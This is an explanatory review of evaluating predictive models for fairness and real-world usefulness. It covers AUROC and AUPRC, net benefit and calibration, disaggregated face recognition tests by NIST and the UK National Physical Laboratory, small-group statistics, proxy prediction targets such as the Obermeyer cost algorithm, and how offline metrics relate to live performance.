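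They then simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. At each step they made 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept the best one. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking for both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it for the 5% group and made it worse for the 1% group.

The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers trained many models on four data sets that are common in fairness research, and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. The more the base rates differed, the more AUPRC tended to favour the group with more positives, with a rank correlation of 0.905. But that correlation comes from only eight comparisons, and McDermott and colleagues call the effect mild. The risk is most worrying where base rates partly reflect access to care. If doctors often fail to diagnose a disease in one group, that group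 will have a low base rate in the records, and a team selecting models by AUPRC could favour the patients whom doctors already serve better.

The claim that AUPRC is better for rare outcomes often appears without a source that supports it. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found the claim in 424. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not contain it.

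Critics of AUROC are right that it can hide many false alarms, but a team can address this by reporting precision or net benefit at the threshold it plans to use. Replacing AUROC with AUPRC changes which mistakes count most, and a low base rate alone doesn't justify that change.

### Expert guidance

Two groups of experts have tried to turn these arguments into advice. One works on image analysis. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024) asked the organisers of 138 competitions why they had chosen their metrics. In 24% of the competitions, the organisers had followed common practice. A panel of 62 experts then listed 37 sources of error, including the failure to consider that some mistakes are worse than others.

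One of their examples is a program that marks tumours in brain scans. It finds 94% of the tumour voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) but only 50% of the tumours, because it misses a small one entirely. A doctor who wants to know whether a cancer has spread needs the second figure. Following common practice can also spread mistakes. A well-known 2018 contest on finding cells in images called its score "mean average precision" although it used a different formula, and later papers copied the name.

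The companion guide, *Metrics reloaded* (2022), has researchers describe their problem before they look at any metrics. They first decide what kind of task it is, such as classifying a whole image or finding separate objects in it. They then create a "problem fingerprint", which records the properties that affect the choice of metric, and the guide recommends metrics to match. The brain-scan team would have to state at the start that it needed to find every tumour, which would rule out relying on a voxel count.

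The other group, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, works on medical prediction. Their *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assessed 32 measures. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the review in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. They wanted a measure to be proper, as the Brier score and log loss are, and either to describe statistical performance alone or to account correctly for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures met both conditions, and only F1 met neither.

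One test of performance measures used ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and data from 894 women. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery if the risk is at least 10%. At that threshold, the model flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without. Its AUROC was 0.91, and its net benefit at the 10% threshold was 0.44.

The model has a high AUROC of 0.91, but giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. Compared with that policy, the model spares 296 women an unnecessary operation and misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 misses cancel out 180 of the 296, which leaves a gain equal to 116 avoided operations. That gain is worthwhile, but it can't be calculated from the AUROC. The model's advantage is small partly because nearly half of these women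 had cancer, so operating on everyone was already a fairly good policy.

ADNEX also shows why proper measures matter. The model's probabilities were too low, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, the Brier score and log loss improved, but accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got worse. The correction raised many women's predicted risks above 10%, so the model found more cancers but gave more false alarms. That was a good trade when missing a cancer was counted as nine times as bad as a false alarm. A team that looked only at accuracy or F1 would have rejected the correction.

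For medical models, Van Calster and colleagues recommend always reporting four things:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies
- net benefit over a range of thresholds
- a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the disease

AUROC does not measure calibration. If all of ADNEX's probabilities were divided by 100, its AUROC would stay at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

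Good results on these measures do not guarantee that patients will benefit. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can rank patients well, or be well calibrated, and still harm them once doctors act on its predictions. Net benefit will also be misleading if the recorded outcome poorly reflects the outcome that matters.

### When the costs are unknown or disputed

Weighting errors by their harm is difficult because nobody knows how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, and doctors and patients will give different answers. Switching to accuracy does not avoid this problem, because accuracy counts both errors equally, which is usually among the least plausible weightings in medicine.

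Some teams try to avoid putting a cost on errors by demanding a minimum recall, such as finding 90% of cancers. Van Calster and colleagues object that such a rule does not correspond to any fixed cost. Model Y reaches 90% recall with 1,150 false alarms, and a weaker model might need 6,000, yet both satisfy the rule. The same problem would arise if the clinic required a recall of 60% in each group. That minimum might be useful as a guarantee to patients, but the clinic could not use it to decide how many false alarms are too many.

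It is better to ask for a range, because people who cannot name an exact cost can often say what would be clearly too much or too little. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A doctor accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated at the 5% threshold, and up to three for every two cancers at 40%.

The clinic can do the same with X and Y. The table gives each policy's total cost, in units of one false alarm, assuming each model keeps flagging the same people.

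| A miss is as bad as | Model X | Model Y | Flag nobody | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 500 | 1,200 | 500 | 9,500 |
| 5 false alarms | 1,300 | 1,400 | 2,500 | 9,500 |
| 9 false alarms | 2,100 | 1,600 | 4,500 | 9,500 |
| 19 false alarms | 4,100 | 2,100 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

Y is the better model if a miss is worse than about 5.7 false alarms. A doctor who thinks a miss is as bad as 8 false alarms and a doctor who thinks it is as bad as 30 disagree widely, but both should choose Y. If one says 3 and the other says 9, they should choose different models, and the clinic needs to settle whether a miss is worse than about 5.7 false alarms.

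A decision curve does this more thoroughly. Researchers plot each model's net benefit at every threshold in the plausible range, redoing the flags at each one, and add curves for treating everybody and treating nobody. If one model's curve is highest across the whole range, they can choose that model without agreeing on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than treating everybody or treating nobody at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

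If two models' curves cross within the range, a team might want an average. The ordinary Brier score is a poor choice because it also averages over costs that no doctor would accept. Critics of the score made this point in 2017, and Flores and colleagues respond with a version limited to thresholds between a and b. They raise every prediction below a to a and lower every prediction above b to b before calculating the score. They then subtract the score that the true outcomes would get after the same adjustment. The result is proportional to the average regret between a and b.

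The approach was tested on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors use such predictions to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, and published risk thresholds for offering it range from 1.66% to 3%. One model, trained with a focus on risks near 2%, had a clearly worse overall Brier score than the others (0.0415 against 0.0263, where lower is better), so a team using that score would have rejected it. Within the range that doctors use, however, it scored best, at 0.000545 against 0.000662.

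A team should fix the range, like the metric, before it sees the results. For this method, Flores and colleagues assume that acting on a flag costs the same whether or not the person is ill, and that the harm of a miss stays fixed while the cost of treatment varies. If these assumptions are badly wrong, a team would need to write out the costs of all four outcomes.

Adding up costs over everyone also hides who bears them. At a threshold of 0.1, X has a net benefit of 0.030 per person in group A and 0.012 in group B, so members of group A benefit more than twice as much from the screening. *Fairness Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics*, a summary of a 2026 review, reports that such differences get little attention in fairness assessments of medical models. Y has a lower total cost than X, but its total would be the same if it found all 400 ill people in group A and only 50 of the 100 in group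 B.

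## The case for testing each group separately

The clinic has to count Model Y's misses in each group to find out whether they fall mostly on people in group B. Advocates of disaggregated evaluation want every test to include such counts. The check takes little extra work if the team knows who belongs to which group, since it reuses predictions and true answers the team already has.

### Choosing the groups, the metric and the comparison

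TensorFlow's guidance recommends comparing as many groups as the product may affect, because nobody knows in advance where performance will differ. Race, sex, age and disability are common choices. Some products need other groupings, such as by accent for a speech recogniser or by job for a hiring tool.

The team then picks the error that does the most harm to the people in those groups. If a camera app fails to detect someone's face, the app is useless to them, while a false detection is a slight annoyance. TensorFlow therefore advises comparing miss rates across groups for such an app. A filter for abusive comments silences innocent people when it flags harmless comments and exposes others to abuse when it misses abusive ones, so its developers should compare both error rates.

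The same gap between groups can look large or small depending on how the team expresses it. Suppose a model finds 99% of the ill people in one group and 98% in another. The ratio of the two recalls is about 0.99, which looks almost equal, but the model misses 2% of ill people in the second group and only 1% in the first, a rate twice as high. Publishing each group's recall lets readers make either comparison. How big a gap is acceptable depends on the fairness criterion.

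*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) advises evaluators to document all these choices and the reasons for them, since some of the choices affect the results. It also cautions that reducing a gap can cause problems. For example, the clinic could close its recall gap by making Model X miss more people in group A, which would help nobody.

### The Gender Shades study

The best-known disaggregated evaluation is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing photo collections contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The programs had these error rates:

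| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, and nearly all its extra errors on darker-skinned people were on women. The combination of sex and skin type therefore matters, because a comparison by skin type alone would suggest that the program did worse on dark skin in general.

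Those figures describe products from 2018. Companies now sell similar programs for estimating age, and the US government's standards institute, NIST, tests them. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that, as of May 2026, gaps between groups were falling among the newest algorithms.

### American tests of face recognition

Face recognition identifies a person instead of guessing an attribute. The program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. It can miss someone who is in the database or falsely match someone who is not. In 2019, NIST published its first large study of group differences, based on 18.27 million photographs. Its scientist Patrick Grother explained at the time that the type of error matters because a phone failing to recognise its owner is an inconvenience,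 while a false match in a database search can put the wrong person under scrutiny.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a current test with about 858,000 search photographs and a database of 728,000. One algorithm produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. With another, no group's false-match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Rates of missed matches generally differ much less between groups.

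Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database. For algorithms that compare the search photograph with each stored one separately, and seldom confuse people from different groups,

false match rate of a search ≈ group's entries in the database × chance that two people from the group match

NIST gives an invented example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million. The expected number of false matches per search is then about 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2 for women and 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008 for men, which is 25 times as many for women, although they are a minority in the database. NIST's real database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. If the formula holds for the algorithm tested there, dividing the factor of 200 by 3.4 leaves a factor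 of about 60 that comes from the algorithm.

Large differences between groups remain in the most recent figures. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, reported that one algorithm's false match rate for men aged 20 to 35 ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on where they were born. A system normally uses one threshold for everybody, so NIST advises setting it to limit false matches in the worst-affected group.

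NIST reports that false matches differ between groups even in high-quality portraits, so poor photography cannot be the whole cause. It was responding to critics who say its photographs are too good to represent real use, and it concedes that poor photographs could make the gap in false matches larger or smaller. Misses depend more on the photograph than false matches do. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of under-exposed dark skin and cameras not adjusted for very tall people.

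### British tests of face recognition

British police search custody photographs for suspects using the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the database's Cognitec software with photographs of 401 recruits and about 180,000 police photographs. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When the laboratory applied a threshold and split the results by group, it found large gaps between groups.

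| Group | False matches at threshold 0.8 | Correct matches at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it missed 17% of Black men and 2% of Asian people. Raising the threshold therefore removed the gap between groups in false matches but opened one in missed matches. It also gave the police fewer correct matches than a threshold of 0.8, at which the software found 99.0% of people.

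The laboratory points out that the choice of whom to search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm does. With equal numbers of searches for six groups and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates. If searches were proportional to arrests instead, their share would fall to 9%, which is still far too high for a group that accounts for 1% of the arrests in that calculation. White men account for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false candidates. Officers review the candidates before acting, which should catch some mistakes, but the laboratory did not test how well this works.

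Measuring a gap does not ensure that anyone acts on it. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025 and called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The software was also old. Its maker, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that later versions had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

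According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the Home Office planned to test a replacement early in 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to review how forces use the technology. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) covers an algorithm chosen for the Home Office's new matching service. Using the same recruits, the laboratory found a range of thresholds at which this algorithm made no errors for any group, which is a large improvement. But only 60 of the recruits were Black women, and finding no false matches among 60 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

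By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were also scanning crowds with live facial recognition, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports no statistically significant gaps between groups at a threshold of 55, which some forces have used. At 50, false alerts differed significantly between groups, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable.

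The verdict at 55 is weaker than it sounds. The software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but the laboratory could not rule out chance as the cause of the gap. Only three recruits triggered a false alert, even with a watchlist of 180,000 people. None of the three was white, which would happen about 20% of the time if ethnicity made no difference. The laboratory accepts a gap as equitable if it is not statistically significant, so a system is more likely to pass if the test is smaller.

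### Changing only the protected attribute

Software engineers often test a program by changing one part of its input and checking whether the output changes as it should. To test a loan model for fairness, they can change only the applicant's sex on an application and run the model again. In TensorFlow, the flip rate is the share of cases in which the prediction changes. Engineers can test a comment filter in the same way by replacing the name of one religion with that of another.

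This test needs no true answers because the engineers only compare two outputs, so they can invent as many inputs as they like. Several tools do this automatically, and *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2024) mentions three. Themis generates inputs and measures how often changing an attribute changes the result. Aequitas starts with random inputs and searches near any whose result changed with the attribute, since similar cases often fail too. The third uses symbolic execution, which works out what inputs would send a program down each of its possible paths.

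A high flip rate is strong evidence that a model uses the attribute directly, but a low one is much less informative. If Model X does not take group membership as an input, its flip rate is zero, even though it misses 70% of the ill people in group B. Changing one attribute can also create an impossible person, such as a pregnant man, and the model's answer for that record is weak evidence of how it performs on real patients.

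### Testing the data before training

Training a large model is expensive, so engineers would like to find problems in the data first. Shome and colleagues examined whether a check on the training labels can predict the result of a fairness test on the finished model. They used two measures of the gap in favourable outcomes:

- difference = P(favourable | disadvantaged group) − P(favourable | advantaged group)
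- ratio = P(favourable | disadvantaged group) / P(favourable | advantaged group)

They calculated both measures from the labels before training and again from the model's predictions afterwards. Their five data sets covered credit, reoffending, medical care, bank marketing and income. Some had two protected attributes, which made eight combinations of data set and attribute. They tested each combination with four training algorithms, making 32 cases, and repeated each case 50 times with reshuffled data, for a total of 1,600 evaluation cycles.

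When they trained on 60% of the available training data, so that the sample varied more between runs, the gaps in the labels and in the predictions mostly rose and fell together. The relationship was weaker when they used all the training data. It also largely disappeared when they varied the number of input features, because the check on the labels doesn't use the features. They recommend testing both before and after training when the features vary.

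Shome and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data learn to avoid some of the bias in it. A simpler explanation is that their large samples come from the same data set and overlap heavily, so the gap in the labels barely changes between runs and cannot correlate much with anything.

Shome and colleagues also argue that a model cannot be biased against a group if its training data are unbiased, though they call their results exploratory. Model X is a counterexample if its training data resemble the clinic's patients. Exactly 5% of each group is ill, so both measures find no gap in the labels, but X flags 6.4% of group A and 4.5% of group B. Checking the labels is an easy way to catch some problems early, but the model still needs to be tested on each group even if that check finds no gap.

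### How small groups limit the test

Group B has 2,000 people, but its recall depends on only the 100 who are ill. For a recall r measured on m ill people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/m)

With r = 0.3 and m = 100, the margin is 9 points, so the interval runs from about 21% to 39%. Group A's interval is far higher, from about 63% to 72%. With only 10 ill people in group B, the margin would be about 28 points. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, but a better method, Wilson's interval, still gives 11% to 60%.

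Smaller gaps take much more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recalls of 60% and 50%, the clinic would need nearly 400 ill people in each group. At a base rate of 5%, that means testing almost 8,000 people per group. A team that finds no significant gap in a small sample should report the interval, so that readers can see how large a gap the test could have missed.

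Repeated photographs or measurements of the same people add less precision than their number suggests. The Cognitec test included roughly 590 searches for Black women who were not in the database. If these searches were independent, the standard error of the 9.9% false match rate would be about 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory reports 2.6 points, probably because the searches involved only 60 women, and a woman who resembles someone in the database tends to cause false matches across her photographs. The reported standard error gives an interval of about 5% to 15%.

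### Combined groups and repeated comparisons

*Gender Shades* and the Cognitec test each found the worst results for a combination of sex and skin type or ethnicity. But combining attributes shrinks the groups. If the clinic split group B by sex and four age bands, it would have eight groups with 12 or 13 ill people each.

Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false finding. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level and no real gaps exist, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This makes false findings rarer but real gaps harder to detect. The National Physical Laboratory did not use such a correction in these tests.

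The correction would have changed some of the laboratory's conclusions about Cognitec. Its main analysis had 12 tests, so the cut-off for significance would fall from 0.05 to about 0.004. The gaps between ethnic groups and between Black women and Black men would remain significant, with p-values below 0.001. The gap in false matches between women and men overall, with a p-value of 0.025, would no longer be significant. A team can reduce the risk of chance findings by naming a few comparisons in advance and using new data to check any other gap it finds.

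Statisticians have another method for small groups, which is to pool information across them. A simple version estimates a group's recall as

estimate = w × group's recall + (1 − w) × overall recall, where w = m/(m + k)

The number k is larger when the groups resemble one another. Suppose k is 20 and the overall recall is 60%. A group with 10 ill people and a measured recall of 30% then gets an estimate of 50%. With 100 ill people and the same measured recall, the estimate is 35%. Pooling keeps a few unlucky cases from making a group's recall look alarmingly low. But it also makes a small group with a real problem look closer to average, so the team should publish the unpooled figure and its interval too.

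### Whether random test sets mislead

Developers usually split their data at random into training and test sets. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *Whence Is A Model Fair?* that any bias in the records then ends up in both sets. If a past practice caused the bias and has since ended, the test set will not represent the people the model is later used to assess.

Their remedy borrows from propensity score matching, a method for comparing patients who received a treatment with similar patients who did not. It has four steps:

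1. Train a model, usually a logistic regression, on the training data.
2. Use it to predict each test person's chance of the favourable outcome.
3. Look for people with similar predicted chances.
4. If two such people belong to different groups, put them in the matched set as a pair.

On census data split by sex, 19% of the test cases were in the matched set, and the gap between women and men in predicted high incomes fell from 19 points to zero. The gap in favourable predictions disappeared in all eight of Peng and colleagues' comparisons, while accuracy changed by about 1% on average. They conclude that fairness tests depend heavily on the choice of test data, and that the people without a match are the ones at risk of discrimination.

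The zeros are much less impressive than they look. Peng and colleagues match people on the predicted outcome, whereas a propensity score in medical research is the chance of receiving the treatment, which here would correspond to belonging to one of the groups. Two people with nearly the same predicted chance almost always fall on the same side of the threshold, so the matching itself makes the groups' selection rates equal. At the clinic, this matching would pair ill people in group B whom Model X wrongly scored as healthy with low-scoring people in group A. The matched set would show equal flagging rates no matter how many ill people X had missed.

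Their broader worry is reasonable. A group's selection rate is

selection rate = b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate

where b is its base rate in the test set. Changing the mix of positive and negative cases therefore changes the selection rate even if the model treats each kind of case exactly as before. When Peng and colleagues balanced the two kinds of case in the test set, the gap in selection rates shrank by an average of 44%. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on b in this way, which is a good reason to report them. They can still mislead if the records omit part of a group, such as ill people who never saw a doctor, and no random split of the same records can reveal that. The team has to collect data from the missing people.

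### When nobody recorded the groups

Many organisations do not record race, disability or other protected attributes. NIST does not have detailed ethnicity data either, so it uses country of birth instead and chooses countries with little recent migration from other continents. This works well enough for comparing algorithms, but it leaves out people whose families moved generations ago.

A lender can estimate ethnicity from names and addresses. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 60% to group A, and that a neighbourhood contains 0.3% of everyone in group B and 0.1% of everyone in group A. If surname and address are independent within each group, the chance that a resident with that surname belongs to group B is

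(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 67%

Errors in these guesses usually hide part of a gap. For example, if the clinic's method correctly identified 90% of group A and 70% of group B, and its mistakes were unrelated to Model X's, recall would be 64.6% for the people it labels as A and 43.6% for those it labels as B. The apparent gap would be 21 points, when the real one is 37.5. If the method's mistakes are related to the model's performance, the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Members of group B who live in mostly group A neighbourhoods, for instance, may have better access to doctors, and the method would tend to put them in group A.

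People may also object to a company guessing their ethnicity without asking, particularly if it stores the guess. TensorFlow's guidance advises against building a program that infers race from photographs, since it would probably rely on stereotypes, and suggests labelling skin tone instead. A team can avoid labelling its own users by testing the model on a public data set that includes group labels, if the people in it are similar enough to those users.

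A voluntary survey lets people describe themselves and decide whether to take part. But those who answer may differ from those who don't, and some will not trust a bank or an employer with the information. Low response rates also shrink the sample, which makes estimates less precise. If 20 of the 100 ill people in group B replied, the margin of error on a recall of 30% would be about 20 percentage points. The British face recognition tests used recruits who consented and stated their own ethnicity, which gave reliable labels and balanced groups. But the recruits came from acting agencies and the police cadets, so they may not resemble the people the police search for.

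The third option is a trusted outside body, such as a statistics office, that already holds the group data. The company sends it the predictions and outcomes, and the outside body links them to its own records and returns only totals for each group. The company never learns any individual's ethnicity, but mistakes in linking the records can distort the results, and a leak could expose everyone's data at once. Totals for very small groups can also reveal facts about individuals, but if the outside body withholds those totals, the company gets no results for the groups it knows least about.

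## The case for checking the prediction target and the model in use

A table of results by group compares a model's output with recorded answers, so it is only as accurate as the records. Suppose the clinic counts people as ill if a doctor diagnosed them within a year of the screening. Another 50 people in group B were ill but never saw a doctor, and Model X flagged none of them. The test would count all 50 as correct answers. X's measured recall in group B would still be 30%, but its true recall would be 20%, because it found only 30 of 150 ill people. Using a different metric or splitting the groups further would not reveal the mistake.

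Some researchers and engineers therefore want developers to check the prediction target and test the model in use before trusting a good score on stored data.

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. An intelligence test that mostly measured reading speed would lack construct validity, even if its scores were consistent. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied the idea to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Developers can't observe a patient's need or an employee's quality directly, so they build models to predict something recorded in a database instead. An offline test (a test on stored data) measures how well the model predicts that record.

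### How a goal becomes a prediction target

An employer might want to hire good salespeople, but no database records who is good, so developers predict sales figures instead. Researchers call this step problem formulation. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied it at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017.

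A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying. The team's definition of a good lead changed as follows:

1. A good lead is someone a dealer can finance.
2. Dealers have different rules, so the model should predict which dealer would finance which person. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp.
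3. Credit scores strongly influence dealers, so the model should predict credit scores. CarCorp had rough score ranges for about 10% of its leads.
4. Market research suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the model should predict whether a person's score is above 500.

Many people scored between 476 and 525, a range that spans the cutoff. The models were barely better than chance at separating those above the cutoff from those below it, and the company eventually halted the project.

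Even if the model had succeeded, its test score would have measured only how well it predicted credit scores. Suppose each definition agreed with the next 90% of the time, with independent errors equally likely in both directions. A model that predicted the credit-score class with 90% accuracy would then match the original idea of a good lead only about 70% of the time.

The change of target also mattered for borrowers. The earlier plan could have matched someone with a credit score of 450 to a dealer willing to lend to them, but the final plan made that person a bad lead for every dealer. Missing data led to the change, and Passi and Barocas conclude that teams rarely consider such ethical questions explicitly when they define a problem. They studied only one company, CarCorp, though they saw similar dynamics in several of its other projects.

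A target can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Arrest records are a common stand-in for crime, but police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, so people there are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would overstate those people's share of crime and still get a perfect test score.

### The health algorithm that predicted cost

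The best-known case of a badly chosen target is an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, linked its 2013–2015 scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to the patients' insurance claims and medical records.

The care programme offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex health needs. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, scored patients by using one year's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs in the next year.

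Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. For a score R and an outcome Y, this requires

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

where E is the average. In words, Black and white patients with the same score should have the same average outcome. When Y was cost, this was nearly true. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year on average and white patients $34,059. A team that ran a disaggregated evaluation against the recorded target would have found little wrong.

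Black and white patients with the same score differed substantially in health. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

Both results can be true because the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. A more accurate prediction of cost would not have helped, since the costs understated Black patients' needs.

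To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual health, which no model has in advance, and swapped patients in only one direction. It is often misunderstood, as when Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, present it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained in the same way on different targets are a better guide to what a new target can achieve. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

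| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. That is well short of 46.5%, but it is a large increase for a change that required no new inputs or training method.

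The manufacturer had reasonable grounds for predicting cost, since the programme was partly meant to save money and cost is easy to measure, while health has no single agreed measure. But such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so even a hospital that cared only about its budget should have preferred a model trained on avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) to one trained on total costs. The 3% of patients whom the avoidable-cost model ranked highest accounted for more of these costs than the total-cost model's top 3%, and included about 50% more Black patients.

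Chronic conditions are an imperfect target too, because the records leave out undiagnosed illness and the sickest patients are not always the ones extra care would help most. When the right target is uncertain, a team can train models on several plausible ones and compare which patients each model selects. The choice matters little if the lists are similar. But if they differ as much as these did, someone has to decide what the programme is for, and Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to record who made that decision and which alternatives they considered.

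Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

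### Whether offline gains carry over into use

A model that predicts the right thing can still perform poorly after release, for example because the people it serves differ from those in the data used to build and test it. Epic, an American maker of health-record software, sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) measured 0.63 when they tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the threshold they examined, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

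Wong and colleagues used stored records from a new place. Online companies can go further and compare an offline result with what happens when customers use the model. At the travel site Booking.com, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 successful machine learning models*, examined 23 comparisons of a new version of a model with the old one. For each, they had the improvement in the offline metric and the change in a business metric from a randomised trial. The correlation between the two was −0.1, with a 90% interval from −0.45 to 0.27.

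With only 23 cases, the interval leaves room for a modest positive relationship, but it is hard to reconcile with a strong one. Bernardi and colleagues offer several explanations:

- The old model may already have captured most of the available value.
- The two versions may agree about nearly every customer, so that few people see any difference.
- The offline metric may reward something like clicks, which do not always lead to bookings.
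- Customers may find very accurate predictions unsettling.

A better model may also be slower. When Booking.com deliberately increased its response time by about 30%, the share of visitors who made a booking fell by about 0.5%. An offline test that measures only prediction quality would miss this loss.

Amazon's experience was much more encouraging. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of models that rank products in search results. They recorded which model in each pair led shoppers to buy more items, then checked whether 36 offline metrics picked the same winner. The best metrics gave each product a credit of

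credit = purchases / log₂(1 + position in the list)

so a purchased item earned full credit in first place and half in third. These metrics picked the live winner in 107 of the 114 pairs, and in 98 of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant live difference.

The result depended heavily on what the offline metrics counted. Wang and colleagues also tried a seemingly more careful label, which divided a product's purchases by the number of times shoppers had seen it and corrected for its position on the page. Metrics based on this label picked the winner of the live test only 62% to 75% of the time. The simpler labels were closer to the number of items sold, which the live test measured.

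The findings from Booking.com and Amazon are compatible. Wang and colleagues asked only which model would perform better, while Bernardi and colleagues compared the sizes of the gains, which are harder to predict. Amazon's offline labels also recorded nearly the same thing as its live metric. Offline tests can therefore work well for choosing between models when the stored data are recent and the label closely matches the live goal, but hospitals and welfare offices rarely have labels that good.

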